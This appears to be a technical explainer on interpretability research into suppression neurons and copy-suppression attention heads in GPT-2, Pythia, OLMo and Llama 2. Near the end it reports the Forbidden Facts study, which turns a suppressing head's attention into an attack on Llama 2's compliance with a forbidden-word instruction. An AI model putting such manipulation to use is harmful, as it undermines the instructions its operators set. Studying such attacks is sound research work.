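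Lad and colleagues fit these results into a proposed sequence of four stages. In the third, "prediction ensembling", many components jointly build up a prediction. In the fourth, "residual sharpening", the final layers remove features that would add noise to it. They tracked the prediction across layers with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model. The intermediate prediction approaches the final one fastest where prediction neurons are becoming more common. Near the end, prediction neurons become rarer, yet the intermediate prediction keeps approaching the final one, sometimes at an increasing rate. They take this as a sign that another mechanism is acting in the last layers, and suppression neurons are their main candidate. But the evidence is a correlation across layers, and attention heads in the same layers could also contribute.

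"Sharpening" may also be the wrong word for some models. Lowering the logits of unlikely tokens makes a prediction more confident, but lowering the logit of the most likely token makes it less confident. In some models, including Pythia, the prediction becomes less certain in the final layers. The shape of a neuron's list doesn't show which effect the neuron has, because the list doesn't include which tokens were most likely when the neuron fired.

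The proportions differ greatly between model families. Lad and colleagues report that in the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons. They put this at five to eight times the density in GPT-2 and three to seven times that in Pythia. If those ratios hold for suppression neurons alone, they would make up 3% to 5% of the neurons in a GPT-2 layer.

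A looped model runs one block of layers several times, then runs a final group of layers, the coda, once. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counted prediction and suppression neurons in several looped models and found them in roughly the same order as in ordinary models. In most of the looped models these neurons are in the coda, but in Ouro they are also in the repeated block. A neuron in the repeated block has the same output weights on every pass, so the test gives it one label for all passes, including early ones whose output the model will process many more times.

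### Why the test suits late layers

The product W_U w_out omits any effect a neuron has through later layers. Neurons in the last layer have no such effects, but the earlier a neuron's layer, the more the product is likely to miss.

A neuron in an early layer may therefore suppress tokens even if its kurtosis is low. It might write a vector that doesn't single out any tokens when multiplied by W_U, but that a later layer converts into lower logits for particular tokens. Lad and colleagues give a reason to expect such vectors. They trained simple linear classifiers to tell from the residual stream whether a word, such as "bank", has the same meaning in two sentences. The classifiers did best in the middle layers, where the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions. The middle layers evidently hold useful information that the unembedding can't yet turn into a prediction.

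High kurtosis can mislead in early layers too, especially with tied embeddings, where each token's embedding and unembedding vectors are the same. Early neurons in GPT-2 help build a fuller representation of the current token. If one of them writes along the embeddings of a few related words, it also writes along their unembedding vectors, so it looks like a prediction neuron even though it may only be adding information about the current token. A neuron that writes in the opposite direction looks like a suppression neuron for the same reason.

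Prediction neurons might appear to become more common after the midpoint partly because that is where W_U becomes a suitable way to read the residual stream. The logit lens can't test this, because it also relies on W_U. The switch to suppression neurons at the end is harder to explain this way, since the same matrix and statistics identify both types.

### Choosing a cutoff

Neither skew nor kurtosis has a natural boundary between suppression neurons and the rest. Gurnee and colleagues use a kurtosis of 10 as the cutoff in their plots. For GPT-2 Medium, they show the distribution of skew among neurons above the cutoff in the last four layers, and for Pythia, they plot skew separately for neurons above and below it. They don't argue that 10 marks a real division, so it is better treated as a convention.

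The kurtosis cutoff should depend on whether the tail is large enough to affect predictions, rather than on statistical significance. For 50,257 independent draws from a Gaussian, the kurtosis has a standard error of only about 0.02, so even a value of 3.1 would be significantly above the Gaussian value of 3. Tokens aren't independent, because related words have similar vectors, but a cutoff based on significance would still admit a huge number of neurons with almost no tail.

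If the background is random, the same cosine cutoff also lies more standard deviations from zero in a wider model. A cosine of −0.3 is about 8 standard deviations from zero in GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, and about 15 in Phi-2, which has 2,560. Raising these distances to the fourth power makes each suppressed token count about 11 times as much in Phi-2. This might explain some of the difference between Phi and GPT-2, but it can't explain all of it, because the largest Pythia model is wider than any of the Phi models and still has a lower density.

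A useful baseline replaces w_out with random vectors while keeping the trained W_U. If tokens cluster in the unembedding, even a random vector may get a kurtosis above 3, so the cutoff should be well above what most random vectors reach. Avrahamy and colleagues instead followed OLMo-2 7B through training on 4 trillion tokens. The median neuron's excess kurtosis started close to 0, rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, with the highest values around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers. Training clearly produces the heavy tails, but it changes both W_U and w_out, so this comparison can't show how much of the rise comes from each.

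The safest way to count suppression neurons is to report the number at several cutoffs, such as 5, 10 and 20, and to require a minimum absolute skew. Without that minimum, a neuron with two nearly equal tails could be counted as a suppression neuron because of a skew of −0.01. If the pattern across layers is the same under all these choices, the exact cutoff matters little.

### What high kurtosis is evidence of

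High kurtosis directly shows only that a neuron's list has heavier tails than a Gaussian, with some tokens unusually far from the mean. To test whether it also indicates that a neuron represents a single concept, Avrahamy and colleagues compared the kurtosis of concept vectors with that of random neurons from the same layers. Concept vectors are neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier researchers had linked to particular concepts. They promote coherent sets of tokens, and removing them makes the model worse at producing knowledge about the concept. The median concept vector's kurtosis was at the 90th percentile of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B.

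The difference is clear, but using it to classify a single neuron leaves much room for error. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, of which 20 are known concept vectors, and the percentiles are those of OLMo-7B. A cutoff at the median kurtosis of the known concept vectors selects about 500 neurons, including only ten of those 20. The other 490 aren't necessarily mistakes, since some may represent concepts that nobody has labelled. Still, a high kurtosis would only be a reason to examine a neuron, and the cutoff misses too many concept vectors to dismiss a neuron because its kurtosis is average.

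The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the concept vectors are known partly for the coherent tokens in their lists. A list with a few prominent tokens is easier to recognise as coherent and is also likely to have a high kurtosis, so a neuron that represents a concept without favouring a few tokens would be less likely to be among the known examples.

Finally, these neurons were known for promoting tokens, so the comparison doesn't test whether high kurtosis with a negative skew identifies neurons that suppress a single concept. Both models also use gated neurons, so the sign of the skew doesn't reliably show whether a neuron promotes or suppresses tokens.

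## Why the sign is uncertain in gated neurons

The sign of a neuron's skew does not reliably indicate suppression in Llama, OLMo and Gemma, because these models use gated neurons, whose strong activations can be positive or negative.

### How a gated neuron works

A gated neuron has two vectors of input weights, a gate vector w_gate and a linear input vector w_in. Its activation is

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

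where x is the normalised residual stream and Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). The neuron then adds a times w_out to the stream, as an ordinary neuron does. Gemma uses GELU instead of Swish, which makes little difference here. Swish(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative. The gate therefore controls how much of the linear input gets through, while the linear input can have either sign.

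Suppose a neuron's output weights point away from the unembedding vector of "when", so the entry for "when" in W_U w_out is strongly negative. On some text, the gate input is 2 and the linear input is −3. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about −5.3. Multiplying the output weights by −5.3 reverses their direction, so the neuron promotes "when". If the linear input had been +3, the neuron would have suppressed "when" just as strongly.

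Swish also takes small negative values. It falls to about −0.28 when z is about −1.3, then returns towards 0 as z becomes more negative. A gate that is only just closed therefore lets through up to about 28% of the linear input with its sign reversed. Because Swish and the linear input can each be positive or negative, there are four cases for a neuron with a negative tail in its token list.

| Gate input | Linear input | Activation | Effect on the tokens in the negative tail |
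|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive | Lowers their logits |
| Positive | Negative | Negative | Raises their logits |
| Negative | Positive | Negative, usually small | Raises them slightly |
| Negative | Negative | Positive, usually small | Lowers them slightly |

*Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) traces the habit of ignoring cases like those in the last two rows to models that used ReLU, a function that sets every negative input to exactly zero. It criticises researchers for carrying this habit over to models with smoother functions.

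### Why skew alone cannot mean suppression

If we reverse the signs of both w_in and w_out, the neuron writes

Swish(w_gate · x) × (−w_in · x) × (−w_out)

The two minus signs cancel, so the neuron behaves exactly as before. But every entry in W_U w_out changes sign, so a skew of −5 becomes +5. We therefore can't tell from the skew whether a gated neuron suppresses tokens. The kurtosis stays the same. An ordinary neuron doesn't have this symmetry, since reversing its w_in changes which texts make it fire.

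Chance determines which of the two versions a trained model contains. Training normally starts from random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, and the usual training algorithms treat a neuron and its reversed copy alike. Sorting a gated model's high-kurtosis neurons by skew alone should therefore yield about as many "suppression" neurons as "prediction" neurons, whatever the neurons do.

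### Guessing the usual sign

Gerstner and Schütze repair the test by multiplying the skew by the cosine between the two input vectors:

cos(w_in, w_gate) × skew

They count a high-kurtosis neuron as a suppression neuron if this product is negative and as a prediction neuron if it is positive. Negating both w_in and w_out changes the sign of both factors, so the product stays the same. The cosine is a proxy for the activation's usual sign, because if w_in and w_gate point in similar directions, their dot products with x should usually have the same sign, which makes the activation positive.

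For most neurons, this is weak evidence. Suppose the two dot products average zero over many texts and follow a joint Gaussian distribution whose correlation equals the cosine c. They then have the same sign on a share of tokens equal to

1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

The chance of guessing the sign correctly is 75% when the cosine between a neuron's two input vectors is 0.7, 67% when it is 0.5 and only 52% when it is 0.05. In the 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze studied, most neurons have a cosine near zero. They warn that the guess is "not very trustworthy", although they found the results interesting.

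A cosine near zero between a neuron's input vectors doesn't reveal the sign of its activation, but the sign can still be predictable in the contexts most relevant to the neuron. Suppose w_gate = (1, 0), w_in = (0, 1), and a token's vector is (1, 1). The two input vectors are orthogonal, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with the token's vector, so both dot products are positive whenever x points along that vector. Gerstner and Schütze call this "double checking" and found several neurons that do it.

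Gerstner and Schütze applied the repaired test to OLMo-7B, an open model with 352,256 neurons. High skew and high kurtosis went together in practice, so they selected neurons by kurtosis alone. They first fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000, which corresponds to a variance of at least 0.0007. They then set the kurtosis cutoff high enough to exclude all the partition neurons, which gave an excess kurtosis of about 231.

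That cutoff is about 234 in the convention where a Gaussian scores 3, compared with the cutoff of 10 that Gurnee and colleagues used for GPT-2. By the formula in the previous section, a neuron that affects a set of tokens equally can reach 234 only if the set is at most 0.42% of the vocabulary, or about 210 of OLMo's roughly 50,000 tokens. A neuron that acted equally on the 351 integers from 1700 to 2050 would miss the cutoff. A neuron in OLMo-7B that acted on ten tokens would need a cosine of about 0.58 with each of them to pass, if its other cosines were like those of a random vector. The cutoff therefore favours neurons that act very strongly on a few tokens, such as the spellings of one word.

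The result was 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons, together about 0.5% of the model. The number of partition neurons, 1,000, was chosen rather than discovered. Skew alone should give an even split between prediction and suppression, so the ratio of about three to one implies that the cosine is related to the shape of the token list. It doesn't show that the cosine correctly predicts the sign of the activation.

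### Comparing what a neuron reads and writes

Gerstner and Schütze's main test measures the cosine between w_in and w_out, without using the vocabulary. This cosine stays the same when both vectors change sign. The cosine between w_gate and w_out changes sign in that case, so only its size matters. A cutoff of 0.5 for both cosines puts every neuron into one of six classes.

| | w_out aligned with w_gate, in either direction | w_out not aligned with w_gate |
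|---|---|---|
| w_out points along w_in | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| w_out points against w_in | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| w_out aligned with w_in in neither direction | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Suppose a neuron's gate opens when the residual stream contains the direction for "review". An enrichment neuron then writes more of that direction, and a depletion neuron writes its negative. In the conditional classes, the gate detects something else, such as whether the next word should be a verb, and the neuron strengthens or weakens whatever w_in detects. A proportional-change neuron might use its gate to detect "review" and its linear input to detect whether a verb should follow. It would write "review" if a verb should follow and the negative of "review" if not. An orthogonal-output neuron writes something different from what it reads.

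In all 12 models, which come from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, the median cosine between w_in and w_out is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons fall outside the orthogonal-output class, rising to half in layers 7 to 11, and over 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. Depletion neurons are much rarer and appear mainly in the last few layers. Some models also have many conditional depletion neurons. They make up 17% of the neurons in layer 9 of OLMo-1B, which has 16 layers.

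GPT-2 shows nearly the opposite order, with the neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights mostly in earlier layers. Gerstner and Schütze note this from Gurnee and colleagues' measurements and conclude that findings about ordinary neurons may not carry over to gated ones. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) reports on ordinary GELU models with up to 405 million parameters, trained for the study. In the largest model, 83.2% of neurons wrote against the direction they responded to, and the opposition among the strongest neurons peaked in the middle layers.

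Oh and colleagues also explain why the weights are easier to interpret in ordinary models. What matters is how a neuron's activation changes when x changes slightly. In an ordinary neuron, the activation changes along w_in, multiplied by the slope of GELU. Averaged over text, this slope was positive for nearly every neuron in their models. For a gated neuron, with g = w_gate · x, the direction of change is

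Swish(g) w_in + Swish′(g) (w_in · x) w_gate

The factor in front of w_in is Swish(g), which is negative when the gate is closed. A neuron whose w_in and w_out point the same way then weakens the direction it reads, even though its weights put it in an enrichment class.

This seems to happen on a large scale. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) examines how an MLP layer partly cancels what the layer before it wrote. In every gated model in the study, neurons with aligned input and output weights but closed gates account for 71% to 140% of this cancellation. The share can exceed 100% because neurons of the same kind with open gates have the opposite effect. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, the cancellation instead comes from active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights. Opposite weight signs can therefore have the same effect on the residual stream. "Enrichment" and "depletion" describe a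 neuron's behaviour while its gate is open, and we can't tell from w_in and w_out how often the gate is open.

### How little the two tests overlap

In OLMo-7B, none of the suppression neurons are depletion neurons, even though both names suggest that the neuron removes something. The table combines Gerstner and Schütze's counts of typical and atypical neurons in each class. Atypical neurons are those whose cosine between w_in and w_gate doesn't fit the usual pattern.

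| Class | Prediction neurons | Suppression neurons | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 21 | 0 | 260 |
| Conditional enrichment | 62 | 0 | 122,347 |
| Depletion | 187 | 0 | 847 |
| Conditional depletion | 87 | 1 | 12,483 |
| Proportional change | 136 | 206 | 23,942 |
| Orthogonal output | 826 | 203 | 192,377 |

Part of the explanation is that the two tests measure different things. A depletion neuron weakens the direction it reads, but that direction may be evidence against a token. If a depletion neuron's three vectors lie along one line, and the signs are chosen so that w_in and w_gate point the same way, then w_out points the opposite way. When w_gate points towards "again", the neuron responds to "again" and lowers that token's logit, which is suppression. When w_gate points away from "again", the neuron still performs depletion but not suppression, because it responds to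 evidence against "again" and raises the token's logit.

Of the 187 depletion neurons in the table, 73 have all three vectors clearly aligned. The repaired test labels all 73 as prediction neurons, which means their gate vectors point away from their tokens. If the sign guess is right, these neurons promote tokens that earlier layers have suppressed.

The four classes in the table where w_out clearly aligns with w_in contain 357 prediction neurons and one suppression neuron. Random errors in the guess would have scattered suppression labels across these classes, so the contrast with the other two classes must reflect something systematic in the weights. However, the guess could still be wrong in the same direction for many of these neurons, for example if the residual stream has a large average component that shifts their linear inputs.

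The classification of the 203 suppression neurons in the orthogonal-output class is less certain. They make up 20% of the high-kurtosis neurons in that class. If all of those high-kurtosis neurons usually promoted their tokens, guessing the sign wrong 20% of the time would produce the same counts.

That explanation fits the proportional-change neurons less well, because 60% of the high-kurtosis ones have the suppression label. If all of them usually promoted their tokens, the guess would be wrong more often than right. Some of these neurons probably do usually suppress their tokens, but a single label doesn't suit this class well. By definition, the sign of what these neurons write depends on a linear input largely unrelated to their output, so they may promote a token in one context and suppress it in another. Half of all suppression labels in OLMo-7B are on neurons in this class.

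### Three words that test the guess

Gerstner and Schütze examined one high-kurtosis neuron from each class on 20 million tokens of OLMo's training data. Their records of the strongest activations allow a rough check of the sign guess. Each neuron's name gives its layer and then its number within that layer, both counted from zero.

| Neuron | Main token | cos(w_in, w_gate) | Strongest positive and negative activations | Label from the guess | Effect of the strongest activation |
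|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | review | 0.53 | 13.75, −2.25 | Prediction | Promotes |
| 28.9766 | well | 0.48 | 18.63, −3.66 | Prediction | Promotes |
| 29.10900 | these | 0.50 | 12.79, −2.18 | Prediction | Promotes |
| 30.10972 | when | −0.45 | 2.67, −6.14 | Prediction | Promotes |
| 31.9634 | again | −0.72 | 5.12, −3.48 | Prediction | Suppresses |
| 29.4180 | there | −0.03 | 14.41, −2.31 | Suppression | Promotes |

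The guess matches the strongest activation for four of the six neurons. These neurons are too few and too carefully chosen to give an error rate for the whole model. But the only one labeled as suppression, which Gerstner and Schütze had picked as the clearest suppression neuron, promotes its token when it is most active. Its strongest activation comes after "here or", where the next word is "there". Its two input vectors both respond to words such as "here", but the cosine between them is only −0.03, so the label depended on the sign of a number close to zero.

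In neuron 30.10972, the "when" neuron, the stored w_out points away from "when", so the skew is negative and the unrepaired test would label it a suppression neuron. The repair reverses the label because the cosine is −0.45. The gate opens when the residual stream contains evidence against "when", and the linear input becomes negative when time-related words are likely. If both happen, the activation is negative and the neuron promotes "when". Its strongest activation, −6.14, follows the word "at" in a garbled web page that continues with "as soon as".

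But if time-related words are also unlikely, the same neuron has a positive activation and lowers the logit of "when" further. The neuron can therefore promote or suppress, depending on the context. Its class also depends on the cutoff. The cosine between its w_in and w_out is −0.42, so it is a proportional-change neuron at a cutoff of 0.5 but would be a depletion neuron at 0.4.

We also know how often each sign occurs for neuron 31.9634, the "again" neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) describe this neuron in *GLUScope*, a tool that sorts a neuron's activations by the signs of its two inputs. They reverse both w_in and w_out from their earlier paper, so w_out points towards "again" and both input vectors point away from it. The cosine between the input vectors is now 0.72, so the idealised formula predicts that the activation is positive, and so promotes "again", on about 75% of tokens.

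On 67.7% of tokens, the gate input is positive and the linear input is negative, so the neuron suppresses "again". The strongest of these activations come before adverbs such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later". Gerstner and Schütze earlier suggested that the neuron keeps "again" from displacing these similar words. If so, the neuron performs suppression in the ordinary sense, even though the repaired test counts it as a prediction neuron.

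The idealised formula fails here despite the large cosine, probably because it assumes that both dot products average zero. The cosine describes how the two vary together but not their averages, which depend on the text. One can therefore stay mostly positive and the other mostly negative even when they rise and fall together.

The neuron's most understandable behaviour occurs when its gate is closed. On 17.3% of tokens, both inputs are negative, so Swish is slightly negative and the activation is slightly positive. The largest of these activations often occur where "again" is a plausible next word, such as after "once". The neuron then raises the logit of "again", although its weights put it in the depletion class. These activations reach at most 1.58, which requires a linear input of −5.7 or lower because Swish never falls below −0.28. When the gate is open, activations reach extremes of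 3.48 and −5.12, so a researcher who looked only at the largest positive and negative activations would have missed this behaviour.

### Recording the signs

To resolve this uncertainty for a gated neuron, we can run the model on some text and count how often each of the four sign combinations occurs. Multiplying each activation by the entries in W_U w_out then shows whether the neuron raised or lowered the logits of its main tokens. This product is the same whichever of the two equivalent sets of signs the model stores.

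The size of the activations matters as well as their frequency. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 on 90 tokens and +5 on 10, it is negative 90% of the time, but its positive activations add up to more than five times the total size of its negative ones. It is therefore worth recording the average and the extremes for each combination, and checking some of the texts where the neuron's main tokens were plausible.

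Gerstner and Schütze have published such records for every neuron in a version of OLMo-7B, based on 20 million tokens from 45,734 texts. Collecting them took about five days on one GPU. Determining only which sign is more common takes far less text. With 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the share of positive activations is at most half a percentage point. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so the sample should come from many documents. Finding rare, strong activations requires a larger sample.

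Without such a record, a researcher can still report which tokens a high-kurtosis neuron affects, but should give the sign as unknown. The researcher can add a guess based on the cosine between w_in and w_gate, especially if it is far from zero, but the "again" neuron shows that even a cosine of 0.72 can be misleading.

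## Checking head scores against the running model

The diagonal of M describes what a head would write if it attended to a token whose vector held only the token's identity. We have to run the model to find out whether the head does this in ordinary text. The most detailed such check is of L10H7 in GPT-2 Small.

### The same ranking on real text

McDougall and colleagues ran the model on a sample of OpenWebText and collected the pairs of positions where L10H7 put more than 10% of the later position's attention on the earlier one. For each pair, they took what the head moved from the earlier position to the later one and computed its direct effect on every logit. The attended token was among the 10 most suppressed in 78.24% of pairs, compared with 84.70% in the test on weights.

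The 84.70% is not a direct prediction of the 78.24% because the two percentages count different things. The first counts each vocabulary entry once, while the second counts occurrences, so a token that the head attends to a thousand times counts a thousand times. Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens and nine pass the test on weights, which gives 90%. If the tenth token makes up 30% of the pairs, the share by occurrence is 70%, even though the head behaves exactly as M predicts.

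The test on weights also uses different vectors. It uses effective embeddings, while the test on text uses whatever the earlier layers have put at the attended position. To separate this difference from the difference in weighting, we could compute the share of pairs whose attended token passes in M. Moving from 84.70% to this intermediate figure changes only the weighting, and moving from there to 78.24% changes only the vectors. McDougall and colleagues don't report the intermediate figure, and the two changes could partly cancel. If it were 90%, for instance because the head rarely attends to the function words it fails to suppress, the change in vectors would lower the share by about 12 points rather than 6.

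Equal percentages wouldn't prove agreement either. If M predicts a pass for 80 of 100 pairs and 80 do pass, the predicted and actual passes could be the same 80 pairs or have only 60 in common.

The attention weight multiplies all of a pair's logit changes by the same positive number, so it can't affect their ranks. The 10% threshold only determines which pairs are included. The result therefore supports the claim that L10H7 suppresses tokens when it attends to them, but it doesn't measure how much the suppression changes the model's predictions.

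### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They first established that the head acts mostly through its direct path to the logits. Removing that path raised the model's loss by 0.0102, compared with 0.0016 for removing the paths through later layers.

Their ablation works as follows at each position:

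1. Use the logit lens to see which tokens the model is already predicting there.
2. Rank the tokens in the context by their predicted probability and keep the top 5%. Replace what the head fetches from all the others with an average.
3. Project each vector that the head fetches from a kept token onto that token's unembedding vector. Keep the projection if it lowers the token's logit, and otherwise discard it.
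4. Add up the results, using the head's real attention weights, and recompute the model's predictions.

If v is the vector fetched from a token with unembedding vector u, step 3 replaces it with

v′ = min(0, v · u) u / ‖u‖²

The projection leaves a suppressed token's own logit change intact, because u · v′ = u · v, but it alters the changes to other logits. Suppose the head attends to "prisons" and lowers its logit by 3 and that of "prison" by 4. If the two unembedding vectors have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.52, the projection still lowers "prisons" by 3 but lowers "prison" by only 1.56. The head often suppresses related tokens, and the ablation discards some of that suppression.

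McDougall and colleagues compare predictions by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If π is the model's normal distribution over next tokens and π′ is the distribution after an ablation, then

D = Σ_k π_k ln(π_k / π′_k)

They average this over text for their ablation and for mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect, then compute

effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

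CSPA stands for "copy suppression-preserving ablation" and MA for mean ablation. The result is 76.9% with both restrictions, 81.1% with only the output restriction (step 3), and 95.2% with only the attention restriction (steps 1 and 2). Separately, the two restrictions lose 18.9 and 4.8 points. Their sum, 23.7, is close to the 23.1 points they lose together.

The attention side scores so well partly because its restriction is mild. In a context of 1,000 tokens, the top 5% is 50 tokens, and the head's real attention weights still determine how much each one contributes. The ablation takes these weights from the running model instead of predicting them. The vectors it projects also come from the running model, so it doesn't use M. The 76.9% is therefore evidence that "copy suppression" describes the head well, but it doesn't measure how accurate the entries of M are.

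In a separate check, McDougall and colleagues sampled individual predictions from the 5% that L10H7 helped most, which account for half of its total reduction in loss. They counted a prediction as copy suppression if a token from the context was among the model's top 10 predictions before the head acted, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the 10 tokens whose logits the head lowered most. This was true of 80% of the sample, which excludes all the cases in which the head does harm.

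### How much 76.9% means

KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small logit change, so an ablation can lose much of a head's effect and still score well. In the earlier example, the head lowers the logit of "love" from 14 to 12 while "war" stays at 13, which raises the probability of "war" from 27% to 73%. Removing the head gives a KL divergence of 0.46. An ablation that preserves half of the drop leaves both logits at 13 and gives a divergence of 0.11, so the effect explained is 76% even though half of the logit change is lost.

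The ablation preserves 82% of the head's effect as measured by the net change in loss, averaged over the text, but 45% as measured by the absolute change, which ignores whether the loss rises or falls.

The net figure can hide errors that cancel. Suppose mean ablation raises the loss on one prediction by 0.10 and lowers it on another by 0.08, while CSPA changes the same losses by +0.05 and −0.046. The net change falls from 0.02 to 0.004, so CSPA seems to preserve 80% of the head's effect. The sum of the absolute changes falls only from 0.18 to 0.096, so by that measure CSPA preserves 47%. Cancellation is a concern for L10H7 because McDougall and colleagues found that the head makes predictions worse almost as often as it improves them.

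They attribute the low absolute figure mainly to the many cases where the head is not very useful. In the 1% of cases with the most extreme changes in loss, the absolute figure is 73.3%. They also note that when the correct token is very unlikely, a change in its logit affects the loss but barely affects the KL divergence. CSPA discards such changes because it keeps only tokens that the model already predicts. Part of the gap also arises because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a change. In the "love" and "war" example, preserving half of the fall explains 76% of the effect when measured by KL divergence but only 62% when measured by loss.

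Comparing L10H7 with other heads weakens the result further. McDougall and colleagues applied the ablation to every head in layers 9 to 11, once keeping only negative projections and once keeping both signs. L10H7 scored highest, but many other heads scored over 50%. The evidence for L10H7 is therefore how far its score exceeds the others, since a score of 50% does not by itself indicate copy suppression. This matters for anyone who reuses the ablation as a general score for heads, as *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* does.

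### When the head attends

M contains no information about when a head attends to a token. The query and key matrices contain some, and in the idealised test L10H7 nearly always favoured the predicted token. In real text, the query also contains a lot of other information.

McDougall and colleagues tested how much the rest of the query matters. For the tokens that L10H7 attended to most in its most useful predictions, they kept only the part of the query that lay along the token's unembedding vector. Attention fell considerably in many cases. They then kept only the part perpendicular to that vector, and attention tended to fall in the same prompts. If a second, unrelated mechanism also drove the head's attention, the perpendicular part should have been enough by itself in some prompts, but such prompts were rare. The perpendicular part seems to support copy suppression, but the researchers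 don't know what it represents.

In a harder test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's whole attention pattern from the predictions in the residual stream. They calculated each context token's attention score from only the part of the query along that token's unembedding vector, and left the output side unrestricted. This recovered 25% of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence, compared with 95.2% when the ablation only filtered the real attention.

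The worst failures involved proper nouns and similar words. The head attended most to a capitalised word nine times as often in the real model as in the reconstruction. McDougall and colleagues projected the query onto the space spanned by the tokens related to the attended one, such as its plural, and learned a scaling factor and a constant for every token in the vocabulary. Recovery rose to 61%, but not from weights alone, because the second change adds about 100,000 numbers fitted to the model's behaviour. Large errors remained in 57 of 6,000 cases, and in 39 of those the head attended most to a capitalised word. The researchers read this as copy suppression that their reconstruction missed rather than a different function.

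Attention is also hard to predict in larger models. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied chat versions of Llama 2 told to complete a factual statement without using a forbidden word. In the 7-billion-parameter model, forbidding the correct answer instead of another word reduced the odds of that answer more than a thousandfold on average. Some suppressing heads attend to the forbidden word, but one of them, L27H29, also tends to attend to "California" when a different word is forbidden.

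Wang and colleagues turned this into an attack. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model completed "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" with "California" 96.3% of the time. Adding "from California" to the description of the assistant at the start of the prompt cut this to 17.7%. Restoring only the top suppressing head's output to its value under the original prompt raised it to 37.3%. The head's weights were the same for both prompts, so a score based on them couldn't have distinguished the two. Despite a moderate effort, they could not fully explain the attention of even one suppressing head.

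### Other heads in GPT-2 Small

L11H10 is the second well-known suppressing head in this model. On sentences of the Mary-and-John type, its attention to the correct name depends on the heads that copy that name. When McDougall and colleagues replaced its input from those heads, the difference between its attention to the correct name and to the repeated one fell to 0.0006. For L10H7, it fell to 0.08. They don't report a diagonal test over the whole vocabulary for L11H10, so we can't compare its weights with its behaviour as we can for L10H7.

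Both heads and L8H10 also make the model's predictions less concentrated on a few tokens, while most heads do the opposite. Removing L10H7's direct effect turns the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Looking for heads that spread out predictions helps to find candidates for suppression, but a head could do this without suppressing the token it attends to.

Loss is less useful for identifying suppressing heads. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 make more than a quarter of predictions worse, and L8H10 and L9H5 make most predictions worse while still helping on average. Frequently lowering the correct token's logit is therefore not enough to classify a head as suppressing.

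### Other models

Most of the evidence from other models doesn't test the output-value circuit. In GPT-2 Medium, McDougall and colleagues applied the query-key test to every head. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly lowered the correct name's logit on Mary-and-John sentences. This supports a score based on query-key weights, but a head could pass the query-key test and still raise the logit of the token it attends to.

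Heads' direct effects were measured on two tasks in Pythia and other model families. One task used Mary-and-John sentences, and the other used repeated sequences of random tokens, in which some heads lower the logit of the token that should come next. Among heads that suppressed on both tasks, the two effects were strongly correlated. The suppression was weaker in Pythia than in GPT-2 Small, though it appeared in models as large as Pythia-6B. The correlation shows that one head can suppress in two settings, but not that this could have been detected from its weights.

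McDougall and colleagues also found suppressing heads in Llama 2 by measuring direct effects on OpenWebText, at positions where the model's top prediction was already in the context. The strongest were L26H28 in the 7-billion-parameter model and L30H24 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Their effects were much smaller than those of suppressing heads in smaller models, perhaps because larger models spread suppression over more heads. On Mary-and-John sentences, Llama 2 had no clear division between copying and suppressing heads, so a study limited to that task could have missed the suppressing heads.

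Dahiya and Blondin tested a suppressing head's weights more directly by copying them from the end of Pythia's training into an early checkpoint that still preferred the repeated name. In three model sizes, this produced 35% to 68% of the improvement in the correct name's lead that the rest of training produces. The copied weights include the query and key matrices, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the output-value circuit.

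*Forbidden Facts* does compare output-value weights with behaviour. Wang and colleagues first ranked all 1,057 components of the 7-billion-parameter model by how much they suppressed a forbidden answer. To measure this, they took each component's output from a run where the correct answer was forbidden and inserted it into a run where another word was forbidden. The top 35 components, 28 of them heads, were enough to reproduce the full suppression.

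They then used each head's weights to score how much it raised a token's own logit, relative to other logits, when it read that token's embedding. A negative score means suppression. The ten most important heads had a mean score of −1.22 (standard deviation 0.80), and the others had a mean of 0.12 (standard deviation 0.40).

The two groups' scores clearly differ, but a cutoff would select many heads outside the top ten. If both sets of scores were Gaussian, a cutoff of −0.6 would select about eight of the top ten heads and about 36 of the other 1,014. Some of those 36 could be among the remaining 18 heads in the circuit, or could suppress tokens in other kinds of text, so they aren't necessarily errors. The individual heads that Wang and colleagues describe show mismatches in both directions.

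| Model | Head | Effect on the odds of the forbidden answer | Attention to the forbidden word | Score from weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | L18H9 | Divides by 2.3 | 57.1% | −2.5 |
| 7B | L31H27 | Divides by 1.15 | 0.04% | −0.4 |
| 7B | L19H13 | Almost none | 8.4% | −0.6 |
| 7B | L29H19 | Multiplies by 1.02 | 3.2% | +1.5 |
| 13B | L34H6 | Divides by 2.8 | 40.2% | −2.5 |
| 13B | L39H23 | Divides by 2.8 | 1.0% | −0.5 |

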